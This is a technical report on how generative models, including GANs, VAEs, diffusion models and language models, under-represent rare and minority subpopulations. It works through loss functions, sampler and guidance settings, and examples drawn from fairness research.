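# Mode compression in generative models and the loss of rare and minority subpopulations

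## What it means for a generator to lose part of a population

A generative model is a computer program that learns the probability distribution of a collection of data, such as photographs, patient records or text, and then produces new examples that follow it. The distribution describes how likely each kind of example is. A model that had learned it perfectly would produce rare cases as often as they really occur, and with their real variety. Actual models often produce too few rare cases, or rare cases that are too much alike. This becomes a practical problem when generated records are used in place of real ones, as researchers have proposed in healthcare, finance and law.

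Research on this problem often studies four families of model, one of which is the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained together. The generator turns random numbers into examples, and the discriminator estimates whether an example is real. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the generator's output from the data.

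A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each example into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the example from that list. To generate a new example, it draws a list at random, usually from a single bell-shaped distribution, and decodes it.

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been added to real examples. It then generates new examples by starting from pure noise and removing it over many small steps. Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, describes diffusion as the driving force behind today's leading generative systems.

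An autoregressive language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and a sampling rule picks one.

These designs lose small groups in different ways. In their review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) write that a VAE with a single-peaked prior tends to blend distinct subpopulations, while a GAN may drop rare ones and still score well overall. They make no general prediction for diffusion models, because coverage of rare groups depends on the training data and settings, and the architecture does not guarantee it.

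### Density, modes and distance

If each example is a list of numbers, it can be treated as a point in a space where similar examples lie close together. The density at a point measures how concentrated the distribution's probability is around it. The support is the set of points where the density is above zero, that is, everything that can occur. A mode is a local peak of the density, though researchers also use the word more loosely for a cluster of similar cases. A low-density region is a part of the space where real examples are sparse.

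Schreurs, Fanuel and colleagues (2021), in *Leverage Score Sampling for Complete Mode Coverage in Generative Adversarial Networks*, use a one-dimensional example with three modes. Ninety per cent of the data follows a bell curve centred on 0, and two groups of 5 per cent each follow bell curves of the same width centred on 10 and −10. The density is about 0.36 at the main peak, about 0.02 at each small peak, and close to zero halfway between the main peak and either small one.

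A standard way to compare a generator's distribution Q with the real distribution P is the total variation distance. For data that falls into categories, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. It also equals the largest gap in probability that P and Q show on any single set of outcomes. (Training procedures mostly rely on other distances, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

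A single distance of this kind gives little information about which cases are missing. *PacGAN* (2017) compares two generators that have the same total variation distance, 0.2, from the same data. One of them produces nothing from a region that holds 20 per cent of the real examples. The other spreads its error more evenly and places at least 12 per cent of its output in any region of that size.

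### Compression, dropping and collapse

"Mode compression", which is not a standard term, means here that a generator gives a rare region less probability or less internal variety than the data has there, though it doesn't necessarily lose the region altogether. The second *PacGAN* generator is an example. In mode dropping, the generator produces nothing, or almost nothing, from a region where real data exists, as the first *PacGAN* generator does. Mode collapse means that the output as a whole concentrates on a few modes or on near-identical samples.

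The literature does not keep these meanings apart. *PacGAN* noted in 2017 that GAN researchers had no agreed definition of mode collapse, and usage has if anything become looser since. *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (2026) applies "mode collapse" to any reduction in diversity relative to the data, including the under-representation of valid modes. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) uses the term for a model of handwritten digits whose modes lose variance, which makes the images less diverse. *CADMA* (2026), which proposes an evaluation method, acknowledges the confusion in a footnote. It then gives "mode dropping" its own meaning of too few generated samples in regions that the generator still reaches, which this report calls mode compression.

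*CADMA* also demonstrates the process with a mixture of seven clusters, moving generated samples step by step out of six of them and into the seventh. At the intermediate stages, all seven clusters are still present, but six are increasingly thin. Because probabilities must add up to one, any probability a generator removes from a rare region reappears elsewhere, often where data was already plentiful.

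### Small groups and sparse regions

A minority subgroup is a small set of people or cases that share a stated attribute. It need not lie in a low-density region. In the three-peaked example, a typical member of a 5 per cent group sits at the top of a small peak, where the density is about 0.02. A member of the 90 per cent group who lies three standard deviations from the centre sits at a density of about 0.004, a fifth as high, and so has far fewer close neighbours than the typical minority member.

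In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) audited how much synthetic text reveals about its source records, using separate pools for records that scored as atypical and records with an infrequent label. *On feature selection in double-imbalanced data settings* (2025) classifies examples within a minority group by their position. "Safe" examples lie among others with the same label, "borderline" ones lie near the boundary between classes, "rare" ones form small clusters among majority examples, and outliers lie further off still. A generator could reproduce the safe members of a group well but lose the rare ones.

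Other papers treat the two ideas as one. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) defines "minority samples" as instances in low-density regions, regardless of whom they depict. It also points out that density depends on the distribution used, so an image may be rare in one model's training set and common in the world. *Position: Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data* (2026) more carefully says that rare attribute combinations "often" correspond to minority groups. This is probably right, because a small group supplies few examples and combinations of attributes divide it further, but the overlap needs checking in each dataset. Bi and colleagues warn that a generator may cover every mode in a distribution and still misrepresent a group that clinicians define by outside criteria.

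### A worked example

Suppose a hospital holds 10,000 patient records, 9,500 from a majority group and 500 from a minority group. The minority records include 400 cases of type A and 100 of type B. A generator trained on these records produces 10,000 synthetic ones, with the following result.

| | Real records | Generated records | Generated ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,500 | 9,800 | 1.03 |
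| Minority, type A | 400 | 195 | 0.49 |
| Minority, type B | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Minority, total | 500 | 200 | 0.40 |

The minority fell from 5 per cent of the real data to 2 per cent of the output. It also became less varied, because Type B fell from a fifth of the minority to a fortieth.

The total variation distance between the real and generated tables is only 0.03. It would also be 0.03 if the 200 minority records had kept their original mix of 160 type A and 40 type B, so it does not measure the loss of variety. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) uses a stricter standard, which requires the generator's probability to stay above a fixed fraction of the data's probability at every point. The result then depends on the row with the lowest ratio of generated to real probability, which here is 0.05.

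Strictly speaking, the generator has compressed type B rather than dropped it, but a user might be unable to tell. A release of 1,000 synthetic records would contain 0.5 type B cases on average, and the chance that it would contain none is about 61 per cent. A random sample of 1,000 from the real distribution would contain about ten.

Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, formally separate share from variety by writing a population as a weighted sum, P = Σ πₐPₐ, where πₐ is the share of group a and Pₐ is the distribution of cases inside that group. A generator can get either part wrong, and correcting the shares does not change the distribution inside each group. In the hospital example, scaling the minority back up to 500 records would give about 487 of type A and 13 of type B. The total variation distance would fall below 0.01, but nearly nine-tenths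 of type B would still be missing.

Vérine and colleagues found the same thing in working models. They discarded surplus output until the proportions of men and women were right, then measured recall for each gender, which is roughly the share of real examples that the generator's output covers. Gaps of up to 7.7 percentage points remained for face images and up to 15.06 points for biographies written by language models. The results show that a generator can produce groups in the right proportions and still cover one less fully than another. Both groups were large, with women making up about a quarter of the biographies and more than half of the faces, so the results don't show how severe the problem becomes for groups of 1 or 2 per cent.

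A group can also lose its core, meaning its most characteristic examples, even if other records within a loose boundary of the group remain. The table cannot show this. If type B is the textbook form of the minority's disease, the generator has removed the core and kept the periphery. Alternatively, the 195 type A records may all have drifted towards the majority, so that a lenient classifier still counts them as minority cases although no doctor would find them typical.

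One partial measure of this loss is validity, which *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) defines as the average probability that a real case at the same location as a synthetic minority record would belong to the minority. That probability depends on how common each group is and how typical the location is of each. If there are 19 majority patients for every minority patient, a real case is more likely than not to be a minority one only where the location is more than 19 times as typical of the minority as of the majority. A generator can easily fill its quota of records labelled "minority" without placing them in such locations. Even high validity doesn't prove that the core has survived, since the valid records may all come from one small part of the group.

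### Copying an imbalance and adding to it

As Bi and colleagues observe, faithful generation from biased data reproduces the bias, so generated data can under-represent a group because the training data did. Mode compression is a different fault, in which the generator removes something that its training data contained. Any claim about it needs to state whether the baseline is the training data or the actual population. Suppose the minority made up 10 per cent of the hospital's catchment area, 5 per cent of the training records and 2 per cent of the output. The output would fall 8 points short of the population, with 5 of those points due to the selection of records and 3 to the generator. If the minority instead made up 2 per cent of the catchment area and the hospital had deliberately over-sampled it, the compressed output would match the group's overall share of the population by accident.

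Studies of face generators have found both preserved and amplified imbalances. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, trained GANs on sets of 12,000 faces with controlled proportions of people whom annotators perceived as Black or white. They also examined a GAN trained on FFHQ, a widely used collection of 70,000 portraits. In every case the output matched the training proportions within the margin of error, but only under default sampling. A setting that trades variety for image quality reduced the Black share of the FFHQ model's output from 4 per cent to zero. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) reports that a closely related GAN trained on the same portraits produced output consistently more imbalanced than the data. The two findings may be compatible, because Maluleke and colleagues had about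 1,000 generated images per model labelled by hand. This leaves a sampling error of about 1.2 points either way on a share of 4 per cent, so they could have missed a mild loss.

In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on labelled images and used no text prompts. They distinguish bias, the gap between an observed share and an ideal one, from bias shift, the change in share between training data and output. Bias shift doesn't depend on the ideal, so people who disagree about what share would be fair can still agree on the shift. In a large diffusion model, attributes with a clear boundary, such as eyeglasses, shifted by an average of 0.71 points on celebrity faces and 0.98 points on clothing. Attributes without one, such as "young", shifted by 3.25 and 4.73 points, partly because many images fell near the labelling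 classifier's decision boundary. Shifts were considerably larger in a GAN with a similar overall quality score.

These numbers are small, which is evidence against the idea that every generator badly distorts its data. But they are averages in percentage points, which work better for common attributes than for rare ones. If an attribute found in 2 per cent of images lost 0.71 points, it would appear more than a third less often.

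Even "the training data" can be too vague a baseline. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examined gender and occupation in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Training captions are worded differently from users' prompts, so comparing the output with every training image whose caption names an occupation partly measures that difference in wording. The size of the apparent bias amplification depended on which subset of captions served as the baseline.

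## How training under-weights sparse regions of the data

Even when training data is complete and representative, a generator may not reproduce its proportions. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. A rare group supplies few of the examples used to compute the loss, so whether the model keeps reproducing that group depends on how steeply the loss rises when the model gets it wrong. That steepness differs greatly between training methods.

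### The cost of losing a small mode

Many training losses amount to one of three measures of mismatch between the real distribution P, with density p, and the generator's distribution Q, with density q. The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over real data:

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)] dx

The reverse KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), averages log[q(x)/p(x)] over generated data. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their even mixture, M = ½(P + Q):

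JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

All three equal zero only when P and Q agree. With natural logarithms, their unit is the nat.

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a probability model, means choosing the model that makes the training examples most probable. This is the same as minimising forward KL, because the only part of forward KL that depends on the model is the average of log q(x) over real data. Autoregressive language models learn this way in their initial training, and variational autoencoders maximise a lower bound on the likelihood.

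The example population is P = 0.95 N(0,1) + 0.05 N(8,1), where N(m,1) is a bell curve centred on m with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the divergence, in nats, for generators that reproduce the shapes of both bell curves but give the smaller one too little weight.

| Output in the small mode | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
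| 0.5 per cent | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| None | 1.40 | 0.051 | 0.018 |

Forward KL heavily penalises omitting the mode because it averages over real examples, including those near 8, which are almost impossible under N(0,1). These make up 5 per cent of the data, and each incurs a penalty of about 29 nats, which would be larger if the mode were further away. Reverse KL averages over generated examples, none of which fall near 8. Its only penalty is for the slight excess of majority cases, and this is −log 0.95, or 0.051 nats, however far away the missing mode lies.

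Maximum likelihood therefore discourages mode dropping far more than mode compression. Shrinking the mode from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, as happened to the hospital's minority patients in the earlier example, raises the loss by about one-eighty-sixth as much as dropping it. The error is still detectable with enough data. A thousand training examples would favour the correct share by about 16 nats, a likelihood ratio of roughly nine million to one, while a hundred would favour it by only about five to one. A flexible model with plenty of data and training time should find the right share. When capacity or time is short, improving the fit to the majority can often reduce the loss more than correcting the minority's share would.

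*Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* describes this exchange and argues that no small global distance can rule it out. Its example is the three-peaked distribution from the previous section, approximated by a single bell curve. The total variation distance is at most 0.1 and the reverse KL at most 0.16, yet the generator places only about a billionth of its output in the side regions, which hold a tenth of the data. The paper's stricter pointwise standard, in terms of the generator's density g, is

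g(x) ≥ ψ·p(x) for every x

Here ψ is the fixed fraction, between 0 and 1. The condition guarantees a total variation distance of at most 1 − ψ, but a small distance does not guarantee that the condition holds. In the table above, the generator with 2 per cent in the small mode meets the condition with ψ = 0.4. The generator that omits the mode would meet it only with a ψ below one in a trillion.

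### Why a GAN can miss an unpopular mode

In the original form of GAN training, the discriminator D tries to maximise the following quantity, which the generator G tries to minimise:

V(D, G) = E_P[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

D(x) is the discriminator's probability that x is real, and E_P and E_G are averages over real and generated examples. For a given generator, the best discriminator is D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + g(x)). Substituting this into V gives 2·JS(P, G) − log 4, so a generator trained against an ideal discriminator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the worked example, the generator would gain only 0.018 nats by recovering the missing mode.

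The generator also has no direct way to find the mode. It affects only the second term of V, so it learns from the discriminator's scores for its own samples. If it produces nothing near 8, an ideal discriminator rates real examples there as almost certainly real, but those ratings don't affect the generator. Around 0, where its samples fall, the discriminator's output is 0.95/1.95, or 0.487, barely below the 0.5 that would indicate a perfect match.

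Even this small difference doesn't guide the generator, because its updates depend on the slope of D, meaning how the score would change if a sample moved slightly, and D is almost flat around 0. Real discriminators are imperfect, which can help or hurt. Later GANs use many other losses, but *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* observed in 2019 that most of these changes still aimed to reduce a global distance.

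### Why autoencoders blur rare cases

A variational autoencoder rarely drops a distant group altogether, because its objective is a bound on the likelihood. For each example x, it maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z))

where z is the short code, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for that example, and p(z) is the prior from which the model later draws codes. The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds x, averaged over its codes. The second is a cost for codes that depart from the prior.

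With a common choice of decoder, the first term reduces to squared error. The best reconstruction from a given code is then the average of all the examples that might have produced it. When unlike images share a code, their average is blurred. If 95 majority cases with value 0 and 5 minority cases with value 8 shared a code, the best reconstruction would be 0.4, which is off by 0.4 for the majority cases and by 7.6 for the minority cases.

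The encoder can avoid the problem by assigning separate codes to the minority. But separate codes raise the second term, and they improve accuracy on only 5 per cent of the examples. The closer the minority is to the majority, the less separating them improves accuracy.

### What the denoising loss leaves unconstrained

A diffusion model generates by following the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the density, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. Learning to remove noise amounts to estimating this score at each noise level t. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, write the loss at one noise level as

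L(t) = E‖s_θ(z,t) − s*(z,t)‖² + constant

where s_θ is the network's estimate and s* is the exact score of the noised training data. The average runs over noised training examples z. An error of a given size therefore adds to the loss in proportion to the amount of data around it. If it affects a region with 1 per cent of the noised data, it adds a hundredth of what it would add if it occurred everywhere.

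Song and colleagues also measured where this supervision applies, using models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In high dimensions, the noised copies of an image lie in a thin shell around it. On a scale where 0 is a clean image and 1 is pure noise, the shells of different images hardly overlapped below a noise level of 0.8. Generated images left the shells early in sampling, so the network had to extrapolate for most of the process. Larger models' scores were closer to the exact training score inside the shells and further from it outside.

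This extrapolation is useful because a model that matched the training score everywhere would only reproduce its training images. It probably works less well where examples are few and far apart, although the ImageNet experiments did not compare rare classes with common ones.

Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) measured errors in the tail directly in a small simulation, reported in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They trained a diffusion model on a two-dimensional mixture of seven modes with a known density. Training drew fresh examples at every step, about 164 million in all, so a shortage of data cannot explain the errors. They then generated 216 million samples and counted how many exceeded each of four increasingly extreme thresholds.

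| True probability of exceeding the threshold | Error in the model's probability |
|---|---|
| 0.69% | +3.7% |
| 0.13% | +8.1% |
| 0.016% | +15.3% |
| 0.0014% | +22.9% |

The relative error grew steadily with rarity, which is evidence that training constrains the tails weakly. The model produced too many extreme cases, so this is not an example of compression, but the error could go in either direction in another model. When Subedi and colleagues added up the errors in the learned score along the sampling path, they obtained a similar excess, 26.7 per cent at the most extreme threshold, which supports the view that these errors caused the model's excess.

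Errors in sparse regions can depend on the shape of the data and the type of model, as well as on the density. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared the scores learned by three types of model with the exact scores in two dimensions. All three had low errors on a simple mixture, even where data was sparse. On a mixture with long, narrow modes, denoisers built on the U-Net, a network design common in image generation, failed in the low-density tails, where the two models with explicit score-matching objectives did much better. None of the three handled a spiral-shaped mixture well.

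A poor match between model and data can also reduce variety within a mode. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* analyses a small denoising network with a skip connection, which passes a scaled copy of the noisy input straight to the output. A larger scaling factor, b, spreads the generated samples more widely. When the network is trained only at the halfway noise level, b approaches 2Λ/(1 + Λ), where Λ is the average variance of the data across all directions. Reducing Λ from 1 to 0.1 therefore lowers this value of b from 1 to about 0.18.

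Image data typically varies a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, which makes Λ small. The researchers tested this on a bell-shaped distribution with the same pattern of variation as handwritten sevens. The generated samples still had markedly too little variance at the end of training. A similar network learned both modes of a simpler mixture of two round clusters. Because the distribution based on sevens had only one mode and no rare group, the lost variety came from the architecture. A rare group with a complicated internal structure could lose variety in the same way, however many examples it had.

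### Small modes take longer to learn

In *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) studied how training itself can favour some modes over others. They used continuous flows, which turn a simple starting distribution into the target by moving every point along a learned velocity field.

The first experiment used a linear flow trained with reverse KL. The starting distribution and the target had the same number of equally weighted modes, and a simple rotation would have matched them perfectly. Some training runs found this rotation. Others, which differed only in their random initial weights, sent two starting modes to the same target mode and left another target mode empty. These collapsed solutions were stable, so further training did not repair them.

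The collapsed models' weight matrices had lower effective rank, meaning the matrices acted in fewer independent directions. Each correctly matched mode needs its own rotation, and each rotation uses two directions, so a model that learns too few directions has to merge modes. All the modes were the same size, so rarity was not a factor.

The result has limited relevance for models trained on photographs or patient records, because researchers mainly use reverse KL when they have a formula for the target, such as the energy of a molecule, but no samples. Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion training, works from samples and fits the velocity field directly. In the linear experiments, it recovered equally weighted modes without stable collapse.

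When modes differed in size, flow matching learned the largest first. In a linear model whose modes held 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the data, the loss fell in steps as the model learned each mode in turn. In theory, the time needed to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its share of the data, so the smallest mode would take ninety times as long as the largest. In a non-linear network, learning time rose more slowly as the share shrank, scaling as the share to the power of −0.72. At that rate, reducing the smallest mode from 16 to 4 per cent of the data would multiply its learning time by about 2.7.

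The non-linear model covered every mode when given enough time. But the loss levels off between steps, and a developer who mistook one of these plateaus for the end of training would release a model that lacks the smallest modes. Brandon and colleagues found a similar relationship on real images of handwritten digits, though with models much smaller than commercial ones.

### Heavier-tailed noise does not restore rare classes

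Standard diffusion models start from bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, in which extreme values are very uncommon. Some researchers have proposed heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are much more common, hoping that this would help models reach rare parts of the data. Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) tested this idea in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* using CIFAR100-LT, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their version had about 15,700 training images, with ten times as many in the largest class as in the smallest.

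To measure rare-class recovery, they took the share of generated images that passed a quality filter and were assigned to a rare class by a classifier, and divided it by the corresponding share of real test images. They also calculated the total variation distance between real and generated class frequencies.

| Model | Noise | Rare-class recovery | Distance between class frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
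| DDPM | Gaussian | 56.3% | 0.594 |
| DDIM | Gaussian | 46.5% | 0.562 |
| Linear flow | Gaussian | 21.1% | 0.646 |
| DLPM | Heavy-tailed | 11.3% | 0.824 |
| t-EDM | Heavy-tailed | 5.6% | 0.801 |

Both heavy-tailed models did worse than all three Gaussian ones. One likely reason is that a class can be rare without containing extreme values. Photographs of an uncommon animal have ordinary pixel values, so heavier-tailed noise has no obvious advantage in producing them. The paper's error bounds suggest another reason. Under these bounds, DLPM's heavy-tailed process quickly removes information about the original data, which makes pure noise a more accurate starting point, but errors in the learned steps build up in proportion to the number of steps.

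The experiment used a small network and one training run per model. Every model reproduced the class frequencies badly, with more than half of the probability in the wrong classes, so the exact ranking may not hold for better models. DDPM and DDIM share a trained network and differ only in how they sample from it, so training accounts for only part of the differences in the table.

Heavy-tailed noise had some success with numerical extremes. Both heavy-tailed models learned a meaningful part of the tail in a one-dimensional dataset of wildfire sizes. The evidence therefore suggests that heavy-tailed noise is not a remedy for rare classes, but it may still help with rare magnitudes.

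### When diffusion models get the proportions right

However, generative models sometimes do learn rare features. *Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* (2025) trained a GAN, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model on handwritten digits in which one digit was always green and the others always red. When the green digit was "1", 87 per cent of the GAN's ones were green, compared with about 1 per cent of its other digits. The diffusion model also associated the unusual feature with the correct digit in every digit test.

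The paper calls this memorisation because the experiment tested whether models would apply a rare feature to new digits. As a test of coverage, however, the result is good, since the training data contained no green versions of the other digits. The test was not severe, because the green digit made up about a tenth of the images.

*Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (2026) argues that diffusion models learn such data from about as few examples as any method can, but a central part of the proof assumes that every mode has enough examples. With N examples and M modes, each mode needs at least N/(2cM), where c is a constant that allows for modes of unequal size. This is a mild condition for a 5 per cent group in a large dataset, but a group with a handful of records may not meet it.

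The proportions are particularly hard to get right because a score contains very little information about the sizes of well-separated modes. In the worked example, the density near 8 is almost exactly 0.05 times a bell curve. Its logarithm is log 0.05 plus the logarithm of the bell curve, and taking the gradient removes the constant. The score there is therefore −(x − 8), whether the mode holds 5 per cent of the data or 50.

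Score matching, which fits a model's score to that of the data, can miss errors in the proportions of well-separated components, as *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) pointed out. *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang, 2022) illustrates the problem with two mixtures that have opposite proportions but nearly identical scores. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves a similar result for data drawn from several linear relationships, where the signal for correcting the proportions at a fixed noise level vanishes as the components move apart.

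In the worked example without noise, the mean squared difference between the true score and the generator's is about 3.2 if the generator omits the small mode, but only about 0.00008 if it gives the mode 2 per cent instead of 5. Omitting the mode therefore produces a difference about 40,000 times as large as shrinking it does, compared with 86 times for forward KL.

Diffusion models can overcome this because they learn scores at many noise levels. In a standard version, training shrinks the data as it adds noise, which brings the modes closer together. Once the distance between the two modes has fallen from 8 to 2 standard deviations, they overlap, and the penalty for giving the small mode 2 per cent instead of 5 rises to about 0.01, more than a hundred times its value without noise. Sampling passes through this noise level on its way from noise to data, so it can divide the samples between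 the modes in roughly the right proportions before the modes separate.

Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, turn this into a guarantee. They define a sensitivity index, L, as the smallest possible ratio of the loss, averaged over noise levels, to the squared error in a mode's weight. It follows that

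(γ − γ*)² ≤ loss / L

where γ* is the true weight and γ is the weight in the generated data. For mixtures of bell curves in any number of dimensions, they prove a lower bound on L, so a low loss does imply accurate proportions. In experiments on benchmark data, the index also predicted how well trained models recovered the weights.

The guarantee concerns absolute error, and the same absolute error matters more for a small group. An error of three percentage points is minor for a mode with 40 per cent of the data, but it would reduce a 5 per cent mode to 2 per cent. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the loss includes noise levels at which the modes are still separate, so the blindness may persist overall. The disagreement may be partly about the type of model. An energy-based model must have the right relative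 density at each noise level, whereas a sampler that starts from noise can set the proportions while the modes overlap.

The noise schedule, which determines how much of the process takes place at each noise level, therefore affects group sizes. Dennehy and colleagues found that some schedules reduce the sensitivity index and make the model give one mode too much weight. Two developers could train on the same data and reach similarly low losses, yet end up with different group proportions because they chose different schedules.

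## How guidance and sampler settings change group shares in generated images

Users of a trained diffusion model choose how strongly the output should follow the prompt, how many denoising steps to take, and how much fresh noise to add along the way. Each of these settings can change how often a group appears in the generated images, even though the trained network stays the same.

### How guidance works

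Let y be a prompt, such as "an engineer". Images drawn from p(x|y), the distribution of images given the prompt, are varied, but some of them match the prompt poorly. Guidance aims at a sharper distribution:

p^w(x|y) ∝ p(x) p(y|x)^w

Here p(x) is the distribution of images without any prompt, p(y|x) is the probability that image x matches the prompt, and w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the formula gives p(x|y), by Bayes' rule. Higher values favour the images that match most clearly, at the expense of variety, much as a low temperature does in a language model. (Some papers number the scale from a different starting point, but all values here follow this formula.)

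Guidance works by changing the score that a diffusion model follows. Taking the logarithm of the target and then its gradient gives

guided score = ∇ log p(x) + w ∇ log p(y|x)

Classifier guidance uses a separate classifier trained on noised images. At each denoising step, the diffusion model computes its usual score, and the classifier provides the direction that would make the image look more like the requested class. The sampler multiplies this direction by the guidance weight w, adds the result to the score, and moves the image accordingly.

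Classifier-free guidance, the usual method in text-to-image systems, needs no separate classifier. During training, the developer sometimes replaces the prompt with a blank one, written ∅, so that a single network learns both kinds of score. At each step of generation the network runs twice, and the sampler combines the results:

guided score = s(x|∅) + w [s(x|y) − s(x|∅)]

With w above 1, the sampler goes past the prompted score, in the direction that leads away from the blank one.

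### A worked example

Suppose that 30 per cent of the images at guidance scale w = 1 show a minority group, and that the classifier gives a score of 0.6 to every minority image and 0.9 to every majority image. Each increase of 1 in w multiplies the ratio of minority to majority images by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. Between w = 1 and w = 5, the ratio falls from 0.429 to 0.085, and the minority share falls from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent.

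| Guidance scale | Minority share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 7.5 | 3% |

The last row uses the default scale of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

This can happen even if the classifier is perfectly accurate. By Bayes' rule, a group's average score is proportional to its share under the prompt divided by its share without one. The minority scores lower here because it makes up 30 per cent of the images under the prompt but 39 per cent without it. If it had made up only 20 per cent without the prompt, guidance would have increased its share, even though it would still have been the minority under the prompt before guidance.

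### What guided samplers actually produce

Real samplers only approximate this target. To reach it exactly, a sampler would need the scores of a distribution that was sharpened and then noised, but in practice it uses distributions that were noised and then sharpened. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove in *What does guidance do?* that the order matters. In their simplest example, two classes do not overlap, so p(y|x) is 1 for every image in the requested class and raising w leaves the target unchanged. The guided sampler still pushes its output towards the edge of the requested class that is furthest from the other class, which reduces variety.

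On the way there, the sampler moves outside the data before it returns. Training only weakly constrains the score in such regions, as the previous section explained. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a large enough guidance scale can make samples end up outside the data, however small the average error in the score is.

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that guidance interacts differently with the DDPM and DDIM samplers, and that neither combination produces the target distribution.

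*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact output for a simplified case in which the images that match the prompt form several bell curves, or modes, and the blank prompt produces a single bell curve whose centre is equally far from all of them. In this case, guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes each mode and skews the output towards the sample that the model generates from a starting noise of exactly zero. The skew has an upper limit, so the output does not collapse completely. Large pretrained image models showed both effects, with only limited concentration around the zero-noise sample.

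This skew works against small modes. With two well-separated modes in one dimension, the zero-noise sample falls in the larger one, and the formula implies that the smaller mode's share becomes

Φ(−√w · Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

where π is its share at w = 1 and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mode with 30 per cent of the data would fall to about 12 per cent at w = 5, whereas the idealised target would reduce it to 1.4 per cent. The actual sampler is therefore gentler than the target in this case, but a 5 per cent mode would still fall to 1 per cent at w = 2 and to about 0.01 per cent at w = 5. These figures would not carry over to photographs, which have far more dimensions. They do suggest that guidance is hardest on the groups that were smallest to begin with.

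### Separating model bias from guidance bias

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split the total error in a group's share into two parts. If Q^w is the group's share at scale w, T is the share that the developer wants, and r is a chosen reference scale, then

Q^w − T = (Q^w − Q^r) + (Q^r − T)

The first bracket is the guidance bias, which changes with the scale. The second is the model bias, which does not.

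To see how large each part can be, they trained a diffusion model on handwritten digits in two colours, using digits to represent occupations and colours to represent genders. The share of red examples rose from 20 per cent for the first digit to 80 per cent for the last. At a guidance scale of w = 1, the generated shares differed from the training shares by about 2 percentage points. The gap widened as the scale increased, with about two-thirds of the change occurring between the two lowest scales tested. Most of the distortion in this model therefore came from guidance, and a comparison that began at a moderately high scale would have missed much of it.

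In another experiment, two classifiers each guided the same diffusion model. The second classifier was trained on a copy of the data with the colour proportions reversed, and it shifted the group shares in the opposite direction from the first. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the guidance signal and not only on which group is larger.

### Keeping shares constant as the scale changes

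If f is the guidance function, meaning the classifier's score or its classifier-free equivalent, the target ratio between the shares of groups a and b is

ratio at scale w = ratio at scale 0 × E[f^w | a] / E[f^w | b]

The ratio stays constant if f has the same distribution in both groups at every noise level, but equal averages are not enough. Suppose two groups have equal shares at w = 0. Every image in the first group scores 0.75, while half of those in the second score 0.6 and half score 0.9. Both averages are 0.75, so the shares are still equal at w = 1. At w = 5, the second group's share is 58 per cent, because raising the scores to the fifth power gives much more weight to the images that score 0.9.

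Even the full condition preserves only the groups' shares. If both groups had the mixed scores, their shares would stay the same, but the images scoring 0.6 would fall from half of each group at w = 0 to about 12 per cent at w = 5. This loss of variety within each group is the less visible form of mode compression. Kim and colleagues prove that the condition keeps shares constant in the target distribution, but they extend the proof to the sampler's actual output only for bell-shaped data and a simple form of guidance.

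The StayFair correction is designed to meet the condition approximately. For classifier guidance, it adds a penalty to the classifier's training loss based on how far apart the two groups' score distributions are at similar noise levels, so the classifier learns to score both groups similarly.

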